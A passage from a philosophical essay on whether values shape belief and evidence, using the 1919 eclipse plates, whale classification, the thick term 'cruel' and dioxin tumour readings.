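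Michael Huemer, another philosopher, defends a principle that leads to the opposite answer. He holds that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it, unless she has grounds for doubt. Jill doesn't know that her belief is affecting her vision. The man looks to her just as he would if he really were angry, and it would be odd for her to disregard what she sees without knowing of any reason to. The difficulty for Huemer is that a groundless belief can then gain some support just by changing how things look.

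Huemer and Siegel can agree that if Jill finds out why Jack's face looks angry, she has grounds for doubt and should stop counting the look of his face as evidence. The equal-evidence test assumes that people know this kind of thing about their evidence, so the dispute does not affect its answer. The dispute is about people who don't know where their experiences come from, which probably includes most people who experience wishful seeing, if it occurs.

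## Which photographs to trust in the 1919 eclipse

Jill had no way to find out why Jack's face looked angry to her. Scientists usually do better, because they record how they got their evidence and others can examine the record. In 1919 two British expeditions photographed the stars around an eclipsed sun to test Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. Two of their three sets of photographs roughly supported Einstein. The astronomers gave the third set very little weight, and historians still disagree about whether the astronomers had good reasons.

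### Three predictions and three sets of plates

If the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, a star close to the sun will appear slightly farther out than it really is. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, listed three main possibilities for a star at the sun's edge:

- no shift, if gravity does not affect light
- 0.87 arcseconds, if light has weight and obeys Newton's law of gravitation
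- 1.75 arcseconds, if Einstein's theory is right

An angle of 1.75 arcseconds is roughly the thickness of a pencil seen from a kilometre away. The astronomers called the middle value "Newtonian", though Einstein had calculated it in 1911, before he finished general relativity. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* argues that the label is fair because the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar value in 1804 using only Newtonian physics.

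Astronomers measure the shift by photographing the stars during a total eclipse, photographing the same stars at night some months earlier or later, and comparing their positions. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised the expeditions. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer, and Edwin Cottingham, a clockmaker, took one to the island of Principe, off West Africa. Two of the three telescopes were astrographic, which means they photograph a wide area of sky.

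| Telescope | Plates measured | Stars per plate | Shift at the sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 7 | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.12 |
| Principe, astrographic | 2 | 5 | 1.61 ± 0.30 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 6 to 12 | 0.93 |

The ± figures are probable errors, so the true error is as likely to be smaller than the figure as larger. For the 16 plates in the last row, the astronomers got 0.86 when they used all the measured stars and 0.93 when they used only the brightest.

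At Principe, clouds spoiled all but the last few of Eddington's 16 photographs. The sky at Sobral was mostly clear, but the astrographic telescope went out of focus. At 3 a.m. the day after the eclipse, after developing four of its plates, the observers wrote, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." They blamed the sun for heating the mirror that reflected the sky into the telescope. When they photographed the same stars in July, the focus was good again.

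A telescope that loses focus may only blur the picture, but it may also stretch it. Stretching moves every star outwards, as gravity does, though it has most effect on the stars farthest from the sun and gravity has most effect on the nearest. Let α be the shift due to gravity for a star 50 arcminutes from the sun's centre, and e the stretching, both in turns of the measuring screw. The 16 plates gave

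α + 0.24e = 0.0435

The astronomers estimated from the same plates that e was 0.082, which leaves 0.024 for α, or 0.93 arcseconds at the sun's edge. But if the heat had only blurred the picture, ordinary effects of the Earth's atmosphere and motion would make e 0.020. Then α would be 0.039, or 1.52 arcseconds at the edge, much closer to Einstein's value than to Newton's. Dyson and colleagues published both figures and admitted they could not easily tell whether the heat had changed the scale.

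Eddington had too few stars to work out the scale from his eclipse plates, so he took it from photographs of another part of the sky, taken at Principe and Oxford with the same lens. He argued that this was safe because the temperature on the island hardly varied, and that it made his five stars more reliable than the twelve at Sobral.

### The charge of bias

*Relativity and Eclipses* (Earman and Glymour, 1980) argues that there was no good reason to keep the Principe plates and dismiss the Sobral astrographic ones, which showed more stars and had slightly better images. William Campbell, director of the Lick Observatory in California, had made a similar complaint in 1923. Earman and Glymour also object to limiting the choice to three values. The results favour Einstein if those are the only possibilities, but if any value is possible, the best plates favour 1.98 and all three sets together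 favour something between 0.87 and 1.75.

Part of their argument mistakenly compares two different kinds of standard deviation. They give the two disputed sets about equal weight because the standard deviations are similar, 0.48 for Sobral and 0.44 for Principe, but 0.48 is the spread among individual Sobral plates, while 0.44 is the uncertainty of the final Principe figure. If the errors on the 16 Sobral plates were independent, the uncertainty of their average would be 0.48/√16, or 0.12. Chance could then hardly explain why one telescope at Sobral gave 0.86 and the other 1.98. At least one of them must have had a systematic error, which more plates of the same kind would not remove. Averaging all three sets would not have been neutral either. Weighted by random error alone, they average about 1.2, which matches neither theory and still includes the systematic error.

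Eddington had reasons to hope for Einstein's value. He was a Quaker and a pacifist, and some British scientists wanted to boycott German science after the war. He told Einstein the result was "the best possible thing that could have happened between England and Germany". He later admitted he had not been altogether unbiased. In his books he reported the other two results but did not mention the Sobral astrographic plates.

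### Who made the decision

Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, concluded from the letters and worksheets that Eddington did not choose which Sobral plates to use. The Greenwich staff measured them under Dyson's direction, and a note that seems to be in Dyson's handwriting accepts the 4-inch plates as the result. Eddington heard about the 4-inch plates by letter around the beginning of October. He replied that he was glad "not only because of theory", but also because he had been unable to reconcile his own plates with the half deflection.

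Dyson was sceptical of relativity, and in March 1920 he wrote that the result had been contrary to his expectations. In a draft of the report he had taken a weighted average of the two Sobral results, which came to 1.83, and remarked on how close this was to Einstein's prediction. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to combine a result that disagreed with one that agreed to improve the agreement. He rejected a calculation that would have helped his side, but in the same letter he described the average as coming "so near the truth", so he evidently thought he knew the true value.

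Kennefick's argument shows that Eddington was not responsible for the decision about the Sobral plates, but it does not rule out bias in how he handled his own. Kennefick concedes that Eddington may have been especially anxious to get a result from photographs that someone else would have thrown away. Even so, assuming Einstein's theory did not bring Eddington's result closer to its prediction. He first aligned his plates without assuming the full deflection and got 1.65. When he corrected the alignment on the assumption that Einstein was right, the figure fell to 1.61, slightly farther from the prediction.

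### The same plates in 1979

The Royal Greenwich Observatory still had most of the Sobral plates in the 1970s. Its staff remeasured them with a modern machine and analysed the positions by computer, and Geoffrey Harvey published the results in 1979. Kennefick reports these values, with standard errors:

- 4-inch plates: 1.90 ± 0.11
- astrographic plates: 1.55 ± 0.34
- both together: 1.87 ± 0.13

The astrographic plates are now consistent with the others. Their new value is two standard errors from the half deflection and less than one from Einstein's, so it is weak evidence for Einstein rather than against him. It is also very close to the 1.52 that Dyson got by assuming the heat had not changed the scale.

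Andrew Murray, who started the project, thought the main problem in 1919 was the method of calculation rather than the quality of the images. Calculating by hand took so much work that the astronomers used shortcuts, such as measuring the astrographic plates in only one direction, which left out much of the information about scale. Their limited resources therefore contributed to the discrepancy that forced them to choose between the plates.

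Samuel Schindler argued in 2013 that Kennefick's defence does not answer Earman and Glymour. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, reanalysed all three sets and concluded that the 1919 statistics were sound and that Earman and Glymour's 1980 statistics were flawed. Setting aside the Sobral astrographic plates seems reasonable even without the later measurements, since the observers doubted them before anyone had worked out a deflection. The case for relying on the Principe plates is weaker, but the result depends less on them, because the 4-inch plates alone gave a value about six standard deviations from the half deflection and 1.3 from Einstein's. The 4-inch plates were strong evidence against the half deflection, but did not rule out other theories that might predict a value near 1.9 arcseconds.

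### Whether theories change what people see

Philosophers call observation theory-laden if it depends on theories the observer already holds. A theory can guide where people look, as it did when astronomers sailed to Brazil to photograph stars beside the sun. It can also guide which data they trust. The strongest claim is that a theory changes what they see.

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson introduced the idea in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) by imagining two astronomers, Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler, on a hill at dawn. Tycho believes the sun goes round the Earth, and Kepler believes the Earth turns and goes round the sun. Their eyes receive the same light, and both are aware of a bright disc above the horizon. But Hanson argues that Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon roll away from a sun that stays still. For Hanson, seeing something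 includes knowing what would happen next, and the two men expect different things.

Even if all this is true, the dawn may still look the same to both observers. They would agree that the gap between the sun and the horizon is growing, and each could understand the other's explanation. Hanson's example shows that a theory affects how people describe what they see, but whether it also affects their visual experience is partly a question for psychologists.

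Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), drew on a 1949 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They showed 28 students playing cards for a fraction of a second, gradually increasing the time until the students named each card correctly. Some were trick cards with the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. On average, the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. At short exposures they usually reported a normal card without hesitation. For example, they called a black four of hearts a four of spades. Some reported a compromise, such as a purple or brownish card. A few became distressed and said they no longer knew what a spade looked like. After students had identified one or two trick cards, they usually found the rest easier.

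Kuhn thought that scientists could fail to see an anomaly in much the same way, until a new theory gave them a place for it. But he pointed out that an experimenter can show a student the card to prove it was a red spade. Scientists can only make more observations, because no one already knows the right answer.

The experiment doesn't show how the students went wrong. Expectation may have changed the colour they saw, or they may have seen the shape and guessed the colour, which would be sensible because spades and clubs are almost always black. The reports of purple are harder to explain as guesses, because no ordinary deck has purple cards, but a student might have been describing an uncertain memory of a very brief flash.

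Jerry Fodor answered Hanson and Kuhn in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point outwards on one and inwards on the other. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them and are certain they are equal. If beliefs readily changed what people see, knowing the lines are equal should correct the illusion. Fodor concluded that vision is largely unaffected by the rest of what a person knows. Two scientists with opposing theories can therefore see the same thing and use it to settle their disagreement.

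Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that people can change how they see, given enough time. People who wear lenses that turn everything upside down are helpless at first, but after some days they can get about fairly normally. He added that a sealed visual system would not be neutral, because it would still rely on assumptions about the world, and everyone sharing them wouldn't make them true. Fodor answered that people adapt to the lenses by moving around in them, not by changing their minds about a theory. This seems right as far as it goes. It doesn't refute Churchland's second point, but that point concerns assumptions that rival scientists share, so it doesn't explain how Tycho's theory could make him see a different sunrise from Kepler's.

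Zenon Pylyshyn made Fodor's position more precise in 1999. He argued that only an early stage of vision, which works out the shapes and layout of visible surfaces, is unaffected by what a person believes and wants. Beliefs and goals can affect where people attend before that stage, and how they recognise and judge things after it. On this account the card experiment is about recognising a spade, which takes memory, and Pylyshyn never claimed that memory is unaffected by expectation.

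The eclipse does not support the claim that theories change what people see. Davidson and his colleague Herbert Furner each measured the 4-inch plates twice, the second time with the plate turned round, and found no appreciable difference between their readings. They recorded small gaps between pairs of dots, and nobody could tell what the deflection was until someone had solved the equations. A measurer who wanted to help Einstein would have had to shift each star's measurement in the right direction by the right amount. Blurred images leave more room for judgement, as Eddington acknowledged, but the argument since 1980 has been almost entirely about which plates to trust.

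### From trusting a theory to wanting it to be true

Trusting data partly because of a theory can be perfectly good reasoning. Suppose that two astronomers each think it equally likely that the heat ruined the Sobral astrographic plates or left them sound. They agree that ruined plates would have a 20% chance of giving a value near 0.9. Sound plates would have a 90% chance of doing so if the half deflection is right, and no chance if Einstein is right. One astronomer has a credence of 0.8 in Einstein's value and 0.2 in the half deflection, and the other has the reverse. After they learn that the plates gave 0.93, Bayes' rule gives them different credences that the heat ruined the plates:

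- the believer in Einstein: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53
- the doubter: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22

The believer is right to be more suspicious of the plates, given where he started. But the same evidence should also lower his credence in Einstein from 0.8 to about 0.42. If he throws out the plates because they disagree with Einstein and leaves his credence at 0.8, he uses his theory to protect itself. This is a danger of theory-ladenness, and it can affect someone who doesn't care which theory is true. The observers' note from the night after the eclipse is important because it gave them grounds to distrust the plates regardless of which theory the plates favored.

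This calculation doesn't include what either astronomer wants. They disagree because they started with different credences, which the equal-evidence test requires them to share. Eddington's values would affect his belief itself only if his hope for peace raised his credence in Einstein above what the evidence supported, or led him to look for faults only in the plates he disliked. He might also have accepted weaker proof because he thought the result would do good, but that would affect what he was willing to announce and not necessarily his credence.

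Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody quote a passage in which Earman and Glymour come close to alleging the first of these. They write that Eddington had faith in the theory because he found it beautiful and profound, and possibly because he thought it would be best for the world if it were true. There is good evidence that he had this hope, but little that it changed how confident he was in the theory. In December 1918 he wrote to the mathematician Hermann Weyl that measurements of the sun's spectrum were "rather a severe blow" to people attracted by relativity, so he could recognise unwelcome evidence. The selective account in his later books looks worse. Whatever it did to his own beliefs, it affected those of his readers, who could not allow for a set of plates they had never heard of.

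Eddington's values affected what he investigated. In 1917, when he was ready to refuse military service, Dyson got him an exemption on condition that he would lead an expedition if the war ended in time. Defenders of the separation view can accept this, since they expect values to determine which questions people ask.

### What rechecking can repair

Other people can correct for one person's hopes if they have different hopes, or none. Campbell reported in 1919 that his photographs of the 1918 eclipse ruled out Einstein's value, but his photographs of the 1922 eclipse in Australia supported it. Dyson, who had wanted the test repeated, only then accepted that no hidden error had spoiled the 1919 result. Greater resources also help, as the 1979 measurements showed. So does publishing the data one rejects. If Dyson and colleagues had left out the 0.93, Earman and Glymour would have had much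 less to object to, and Kennefick much less to examine.

But Eddington's Principe plates seem to be lost, so nobody can measure the blurred stars again to see whether he read them fairly. Having many checkers doesn't help either if they all share an expectation. The physicist Dennis Sciama suspected in 1969 that eclipse results would have varied more if observers had not known which value they were supposed to find. Harvey's colleagues also knew the expected value. Since the 1970s, radio astronomers have confirmed Einstein's value much more precisely without needing an eclipse. This settles how much the sun's gravity bends light, but not whether the astronomers of 1919 chose their plates well, because they could have reached the right value by bad reasoning.

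People who check results also have limited time and must choose which corrections to look up. Kennefick found no paper that cited Harvey's remeasurement except a 1989 letter by Murray and a colleague. They were objecting to Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which said that a later examination of the photographs had found errors as large as the effect.

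## Whether a whale is a fish

Two people who agree about a whale's lungs, fins and tiny hairs can still disagree about whether it is a fish, and more measurements may not help them. Harvey's colleagues, by contrast, could remeasure the eclipse plates because everyone agreed on what counted as a star and an arcsecond. The choice of categories matters to a limited mind because it can't keep a separate record of every animal. It has to manage with a few categories, and it may choose them to suit its goals.

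### King Solomon's ministries

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), discusses people who try to refute the Bible by pointing out that Jonah's "big fish" was a whale. He imagines explaining to King Solomon that a whale is not a *dag*, the Hebrew word for fish, but a *behemah*, the word for animals like cows and sheep. Solomon replies that *dag* are finned creatures that swim in the sea and *behemah* are legged creatures that walk on land. He doesn't care about a whale's genes or tiny hairs. He has to decide which ministry will handle whale oil. The Ministry of Dag has ships, while the Ministry of Behemah has people who hunt on horseback.

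According to Alexander, Solomon isn't mistaken when he calls a whale a fish. He would be wrong if he said that whales are as closely related to herring and salmon as those two are to each other. But once everyone knows the facts about a whale's ancestry, body and habitat, there is no further fact about whether it is a fish. Biologists use ancestry to settle the awkward cases because they care about ancestry. Alexander compares categories to national borders, which can serve a purpose badly but can't be false. He says a category containing herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid, but only because it would be useless for any purpose we can imagine.

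Alexander also describes categories as a way to save effort. Keeping track of how five features of a planet relate to one another takes ten links, but connecting each feature to a single idea, "planet", takes only five. The shortcut works well except for objects like Pluto, which have about half the features.

In 1818, a New York jury had to answer Solomon's question of whether a whale is a fish. *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi and Burnett, 2007) discusses the trial. State law required merchants to pay for the inspection of fish oil, and Samuel Judd had refused to pay for the inspection of whale oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish. The jury decided that they are, and the legislature soon exempted whale oil from the law, which it could do without settling anything about whales. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher John Dupré argues that whales used to be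 fish in ordinary English and no longer are, and that no scientific discovery forced the change.

### What each grouping predicts

Another blogger, Zack Davis, replied to Alexander in 2019 and again, with more mathematics, in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). He accepts that ancient sailors had good reason to want a word that covered both fish and dolphins, but he rejects the comparison with borders. If someone shouts that there is a dolphin in the water, you expect fins, a tail and much else that you haven't seen yet. A category is therefore part of a predictive model, and some models predict better than others. Your goals can determine which features you want to predict, but how well a grouping predicts them depends on what the animals are like.

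A small example shows how this works. Here are seven animals, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Animal | Breathes air | Warm blood | Makes milk | Fins | Hunters need a boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Boar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Herring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sheep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whale | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

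Suppose a mind has room for only two categories. It hears which category an animal belongs to and has to guess whether it has each feature. Its error is the squared difference between its guess and the truth, which is 1 if the animal has the feature and 0 if not, so its best guess is the proportion of animals in the category that have the feature.

Solomon puts the whale with the three fish. One animal in four then breathes air, so the best guess for that category is 0.25. The error is 0.25², or 0.0625, for each fish and 0.75², or 0.5625, for the whale, which adds up to 0.75. He makes the same error about warm blood and about milk, but none about fins or boats. A biologist puts the whale with the boar, deer and sheep, and makes an error of 0.75 about fins and another 0.75 about boats. Adding up the errors over all seven animals gives:

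| Grouping | Error about the four anatomical features | Error about where to hunt |
|---|---|---|
| By habitat: whale with the fish | 2.25 | 0 |
| By ancestry: whale with the mammals | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| By alphabet: bass to herring, salmon to whale | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| No grouping at all | 6.86 | 1.71 |

Solomon's grouping is better for hunting and the biologist's is better for anatomy, as Alexander would expect. Someone who cares about both has to decide how much each matters. If an error about boats counts *w* times as much as an error about an anatomical feature, the total error is 2.25 for the grouping by habitat and 0.75 + 0.75*w* for the grouping by ancestry. So Solomon should keep the whale with the fish if *w* is more than 2.

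His goals affect the value of *w* but not the numbers in the table, so wanting whales to have gills wouldn't reduce the 2.25. Grouping the animals alphabetically is worse than either of the other two groupings for all five features, so no weighting of those features would make it the best choice. It would be the best choice for someone compiling an encyclopedia, because that person wants to predict a sixth feature, the first letter of the name.

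For these animals and features, the mind has to choose between ancestry and habitat only because it is limited to two categories. With three (fish, whales and land mammals), all the errors would fall to zero, and Solomon and the biologist could use the same scheme despite their different purposes.

Davis makes the same point with numbers. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 8, and you have to estimate it. Your average squared error is 5.25 if you know nothing more. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces this only to 5, while learning whether it is above or below 4.5 reduces it to 1.25, even though each answer gives you one bit of information. But if the number is a house number and you deliver letters to only one side of the street, you need to know whether it is odd or even. In a discussion with readers, Davis acknowledges that the result in this example depends entirely on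 the choice of feature.

Davis also calculates how much memory categories save. A factory sorts blue egg-shaped objects, which contain the metal vanadium, from red cubes, which don't. With eight grades of blueness, eight of egg-likeness and a yes or no for vanadium, there are 128 combinations. A complete table of their probabilities needs 127 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. Sorting the objects into blue eggs, red cubes and "other" takes 57 numbers by his count, or 47 without those that follow from the rest. The shorter description loses nothing in his example, because within each category, knowing an object's colour doesn't help predict its shape.

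### Why ancestry does so well

Solomon could object that "breathes air" and "makes milk" are only what a biologist thinks is worth predicting. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, another of Davis's essays, includes a person who raises this objection by asking why anyone except a specialist should care who a dolphin's ancestors were. In *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Davis answers that ancestry is connected to almost everything else about an animal. Dolphins have warm blood, breathe air and nurse their young because they inherited these traits together. They also resemble fish, but that resemblance comes from adapting to life in the water and covers a narrower range of features.

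This is a good reason to group by ancestry if you don't know what you will need to predict. A ship's doctor who had never treated a whale would do better to start from what she knew about cows than about herring. The reason is weaker for Solomon, who knows what he needs to predict.

A reader of *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* raises a more basic difficulty. The world doesn't come with a list of features, and the table above has five columns because somebody chose them. The reader suggests that a mind can find good features by looking for summaries that make everything else about a group of things independent, as the categories in the factory do. If this works, the world limits which features are worth having, and the choice depends less on goals. Davis agrees that his method starts from features somebody has already picked, and that squared error is a fairly arbitrary measure.

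### Categories that serve other purposes

So far, every purpose has been to predict something. People can also prefer a category for its effect on those who hear it. Suppose the programmer of the sorting machine owns part of the company that supplies the objects, and the factory pays $2 for everything the machine labels a blue egg and $1 for everything it labels a red cube. She redraws the blue egg category to include some red cubes. Davis calculates that knowing an object's label used to reduce the average squared error from 13.63 to 1.38, and now reduces it only to 4.12. But if her goal is to minimize the error minus the supplier's revenue in cents, the new categories are better, scoring −151.57 compared with −142.62 for the old ones.

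Davis considers this partly deceptive. In his 2019 reply, he contrasts two reasons for leaving something off a map. A political map can omit mountains because its users don't need them. But someone who omits Everest from a map of mountains because his sister died there is changing the map to suit his feelings about what it shows.

One of his readers asks how redefining a word can be deceptive if everyone knows the new definition. In Davis's example, a seller's receipt lists 60 gold bars and 20 silver ones, but by the buyer's definitions there are 40 of each. The seller might be lying about a third of the "gold" bars, or might openly use "gold" for some kinds of silver bar. Davis points out that a buyer who knows the seller's habits expects the same metal in both cases. This seems right, but it also shows that the buyer needn't end up with a false belief. A buyer who knows how the seller uses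 the word should have a credence of 2/3 that a bar listed as "gold" is gold, however much he wants gold. The answer to the equal-evidence test is still yes, though the buyer learns less than he would from an ordinary receipt.

Alexander's essay was mainly about people, not whales. He defends classing transgender people by the gender they identify with, and argues that sparing someone severe distress is a good reason to draw a boundary in one place rather than another. *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* explains that the same subject prompted Davis's essays, and that he thinks people have to argue for such classifications on the empirical merits. More generally, the two disagree about which purposes justify choosing a category. Alexander accepts kindness as well as prediction, whereas Davis thinks that departing from the most predictive categories always makes language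 less informative, and that people who do so should admit it.

Both positions are compatible with the separation view. Alexander separates facts such as "whales have little hairs" from the choice of where to draw the boundary of "fish", and Davis holds that the data determine the best categories once you have decided what to predict. But a limited mind may remember the label and forget how it drew the boundary. If Solomon's clerks know only that a whale is a *dag* and that nearly every *dag* has gills, they will be confident, wrongly, that whales have gills. They could correct this by keeping better records.

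### Cruelty

Calling a whale a fish describes it without praising or blaming it. Words like "cruel", "brave" and "rude" both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call them thick terms, and contrast them with thin ones like "good" and "wrong", which evaluate a thing but give little idea of what it is like.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), argues that the description and the evaluation in a thick term, such as "cruel", can't be separated. If someone tells you that your child's teacher is very cruel, they have criticised him and don't need to add that he is a bad teacher. A historian can also write that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion, and the word then helps to explain an event, as a factual term would.

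Putnam says that anyone who wants to keep facts and values apart has to divide "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude of disapproval. He thinks this is impossible because nobody can give the description without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Causes great suffering" doesn't work, because surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without being cruel, and a person who deliberately corrupts a gifted child so that the child's talent comes to nothing may be very cruel even if the child never feels pain. "Deliberately does serious harm for no good reason" handles both cases, but "harm" and "good reason" are evaluative too.

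The English philosopher R. M. Hare opposed Putnam's view. From the 1950s onwards, he held that words like "cruel" have a descriptive meaning and an evaluative meaning, and that we can keep the first while dropping the second. His test is whether two people can agree completely about what somebody did and still differ in their attitude to it. Someone who doesn't share the usual attitude can put the word in inverted commas, meaning only the sort of thing that other people call by that name. English has no neutral word for what cruel acts have in common, but Hare didn't think this mattered. In his lecture *Descriptivism* (1963), he observed that we may call a wine good because of a taste that has no name. We could invent a name for the taste and teach it by handing round samples, and somebody who disliked the wine could learn to use the name.

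Putnam's side proposes a different test, which John McDowell had set out in 1981. The test is whether an outsider who had no idea why people object to cruelty could learn the word from examples and then apply it correctly to new cases. Suppose the outsider has seen many beatings and some cruel jokes, and now hears of a father who reads his daughter's diary aloud at dinner. The wine drinkers could rely on the samples tasting alike, but a beating and a diary reading may have nothing in common that the outsider could notice unless he can imagine why people mind about them. Putnam requires only that the outsider be able to imagine having this concern, not that he share it.

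That last concession helps the separation view more than Putnam seems to allow. What people care about is a fact about them, and someone can know that fact without caring about the same things. Davis discusses the word "poison" as an example. Cyanide and hemlock belong together because of what they do to human bodies, and a chemist who had never heard of humans would see no reason to group them. The theobromine in chocolate is harmless to people in normal amounts but can kill a dog. The category looks irregular to someone who sorts chemicals by structure, but quite regular to someone who sorts them by their effect on health. A murderer can recognise poisons as well as a doctor can, and a torturer may likewise be an excellent judge of what is cruel.

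The comparison works less well where people disagree. A death can show the murderer and the doctor who was right about the poison, but when decent people disagree over whether the father was cruel or merely tactless, it isn't clear what an outsider should try to predict.

Later defenders of Hare's side have stopped looking for a complete neutral description. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka argued in 2009 that a thick term can combine a thin evaluation with only a rough description. For example, "cruel" might mean "wrong because of how it treats another creature's suffering or interests", without listing the acts that qualify. You would then have to decide what is wrong before you could apply the word, as Putnam says, but its meaning would still have separate parts. Their test is whether we can restate the word using only thin evaluations and neutral descriptions.

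Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), doubts that the evaluation is part of the meaning. He looks at what happens when people deny a thick description or ask about it. "Was the show lewd?" suggests that lewdness is bad without claiming that the show was lewd or bad. People who see nothing wrong with sexual display tend to avoid the word, because even "the show wasn't lewd" would suggest an attitude they reject. He concludes that listeners infer the disapproval from how people usually use the word.

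Putnam's examples show that one simple description of cruelty fails, but not that every description would, and Elstein and Hurka's approach explains why the simple ones do. But Hare's test is harder to pass with "cruel" than with "rude". "It was rude, and quite right too" is easy to understand. "It was cruel, and quite right too" makes sense if a general says it about a siege, but he still seems to admit that there was something to be said against it.

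The dispute also makes the equal-evidence test harder to apply. Suppose two school inspectors watch the teacher humiliate a boy in front of the class. One detests humiliation and the other thinks it toughens children. They have the same credences about what the teacher said, how the boy felt and what the teacher intended, but only the first thinks the teacher was cruel. On Hare's view they agree about the facts and differ in attitude, so their credences don't conflict. On Putnam's view the second inspector may have missed something true about the teacher, perhaps because of his values. We can't use the test to decide between the two views, because it applies only to things people can have credences about, and Putnam and Hare disagree about whether cruelty is one of them.

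Putnam's argument doesn't depend on minds being limited. He asks whether a neutral description of cruelty exists, not whether anyone has enough memory to store it. If he is right about "cruel", he is right even for a mind with no limits, so his argument can't show that goals enter beliefs because minds are limited. The same is true of his claim, elsewhere in the book, that science depends on values of its own.

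Limits help to explain why people have such words. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two acts that are alike in every neutral respect, including their circumstances, must be equally cruel. An unlimited mind could therefore list every possible act in neutral terms, mark which ones competent speakers would call cruel, and never misapply the word. People have to work from a few examples, probably by imagining why somebody would mind the act. Hare could say that this list contains the whole descriptive meaning of "cruel". Putnam could reply that a mind with only the list would not understand why any of the acts was marked cruel.

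## How many tumours a set of slides contains

Unlike "cruel", the word "tumour" doesn't praise or blame anything, but specialists who look at the same slice of liver can still disagree about whether it contains one. Regulators relied on the number of tumours in one set of rat livers when they decided how much dioxin to allow in the environment. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas used this case to argue that scientists should take moral values into account even when they classify their data.

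### Three readings of the same livers

Dioxins are toxic compounds that form as by-products of several industrial processes, including the bleaching of wood pulp with chlorine. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical reported on rats that had eaten small amounts of the most toxic dioxin, TCDD, every day for two years, which is close to a rat's natural lifespan. Robert Squire reread the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in 1990 a team of seven pathologists read them again at the request of the paper industry. Nobody repeated the experiment. Douglas gives the number of rats with liver tumours, benign or malignant, in each reading:

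| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978, Dow | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

According to the EPA's *Carcinogenicity of TCDD in Animals* (2003), a draft assessment, the lowest dose with a detectable effect on liver tumours was 10 nanograms in all three readings, but the size of the effect varied. At that dose, the share of rats with tumours was higher than among the undosed rats by 30 percentage points in the first reading, 35 in the second and 16 in the third.

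Squire, who worked for a regulator, counted the most tumours, and the paper industry's team counted the fewest. This does not establish that the readers found what their clients wanted, because Squire also counted more tumours than Dow's own scientists did in rats that had eaten no dioxin. At the highest dose, he found an excess of 52 points over the undosed rats, while Dow's scientists found 58.

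The 1990 team also used different criteria. Pathologists had revised their categories for abnormal growths in rat livers in the mid-1980s, and the EPA attributes the lower count to this revision. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about where to draw a boundary, as with Solomon and the whale. The seven pathologists still disagreed on some cases under the new categories, so they voted, and they described four votes out of seven as a consensus.

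Douglas says that the 1990 reading of the slides led Maine to relax its regulation. She probably means a change in the state's advice on eating fish. Tests had found dioxin in Maine fish, particularly downstream of mills that bleached their pulp, and the state had advised people to limit how much of the fish they ate (Mower 1990, *Maine's Dioxin Monitoring Program 1988-1990*). The state used to issue this advice when fish contained 1.0 part of TCDD per trillion, but the limit rose to 1.5 after estimates of TCDD's potency as a cause of cancer were lowered (Mower 1992, *Dioxin Monitoring Program*).

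### How sure a scientist has to be

Douglas was developing an older argument. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, wanted to show that scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists. He thought it was too easy to point out that they choose their topics or have ordinary human prejudices, because a critic can answer that the choice of topic comes before the science and that good scientists try to overcome their prejudices. His own argument goes like this:

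1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. No evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

A scientist should demand very strong evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison, but can accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how unlikely an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project's scientists would set off the first atomic bomb.

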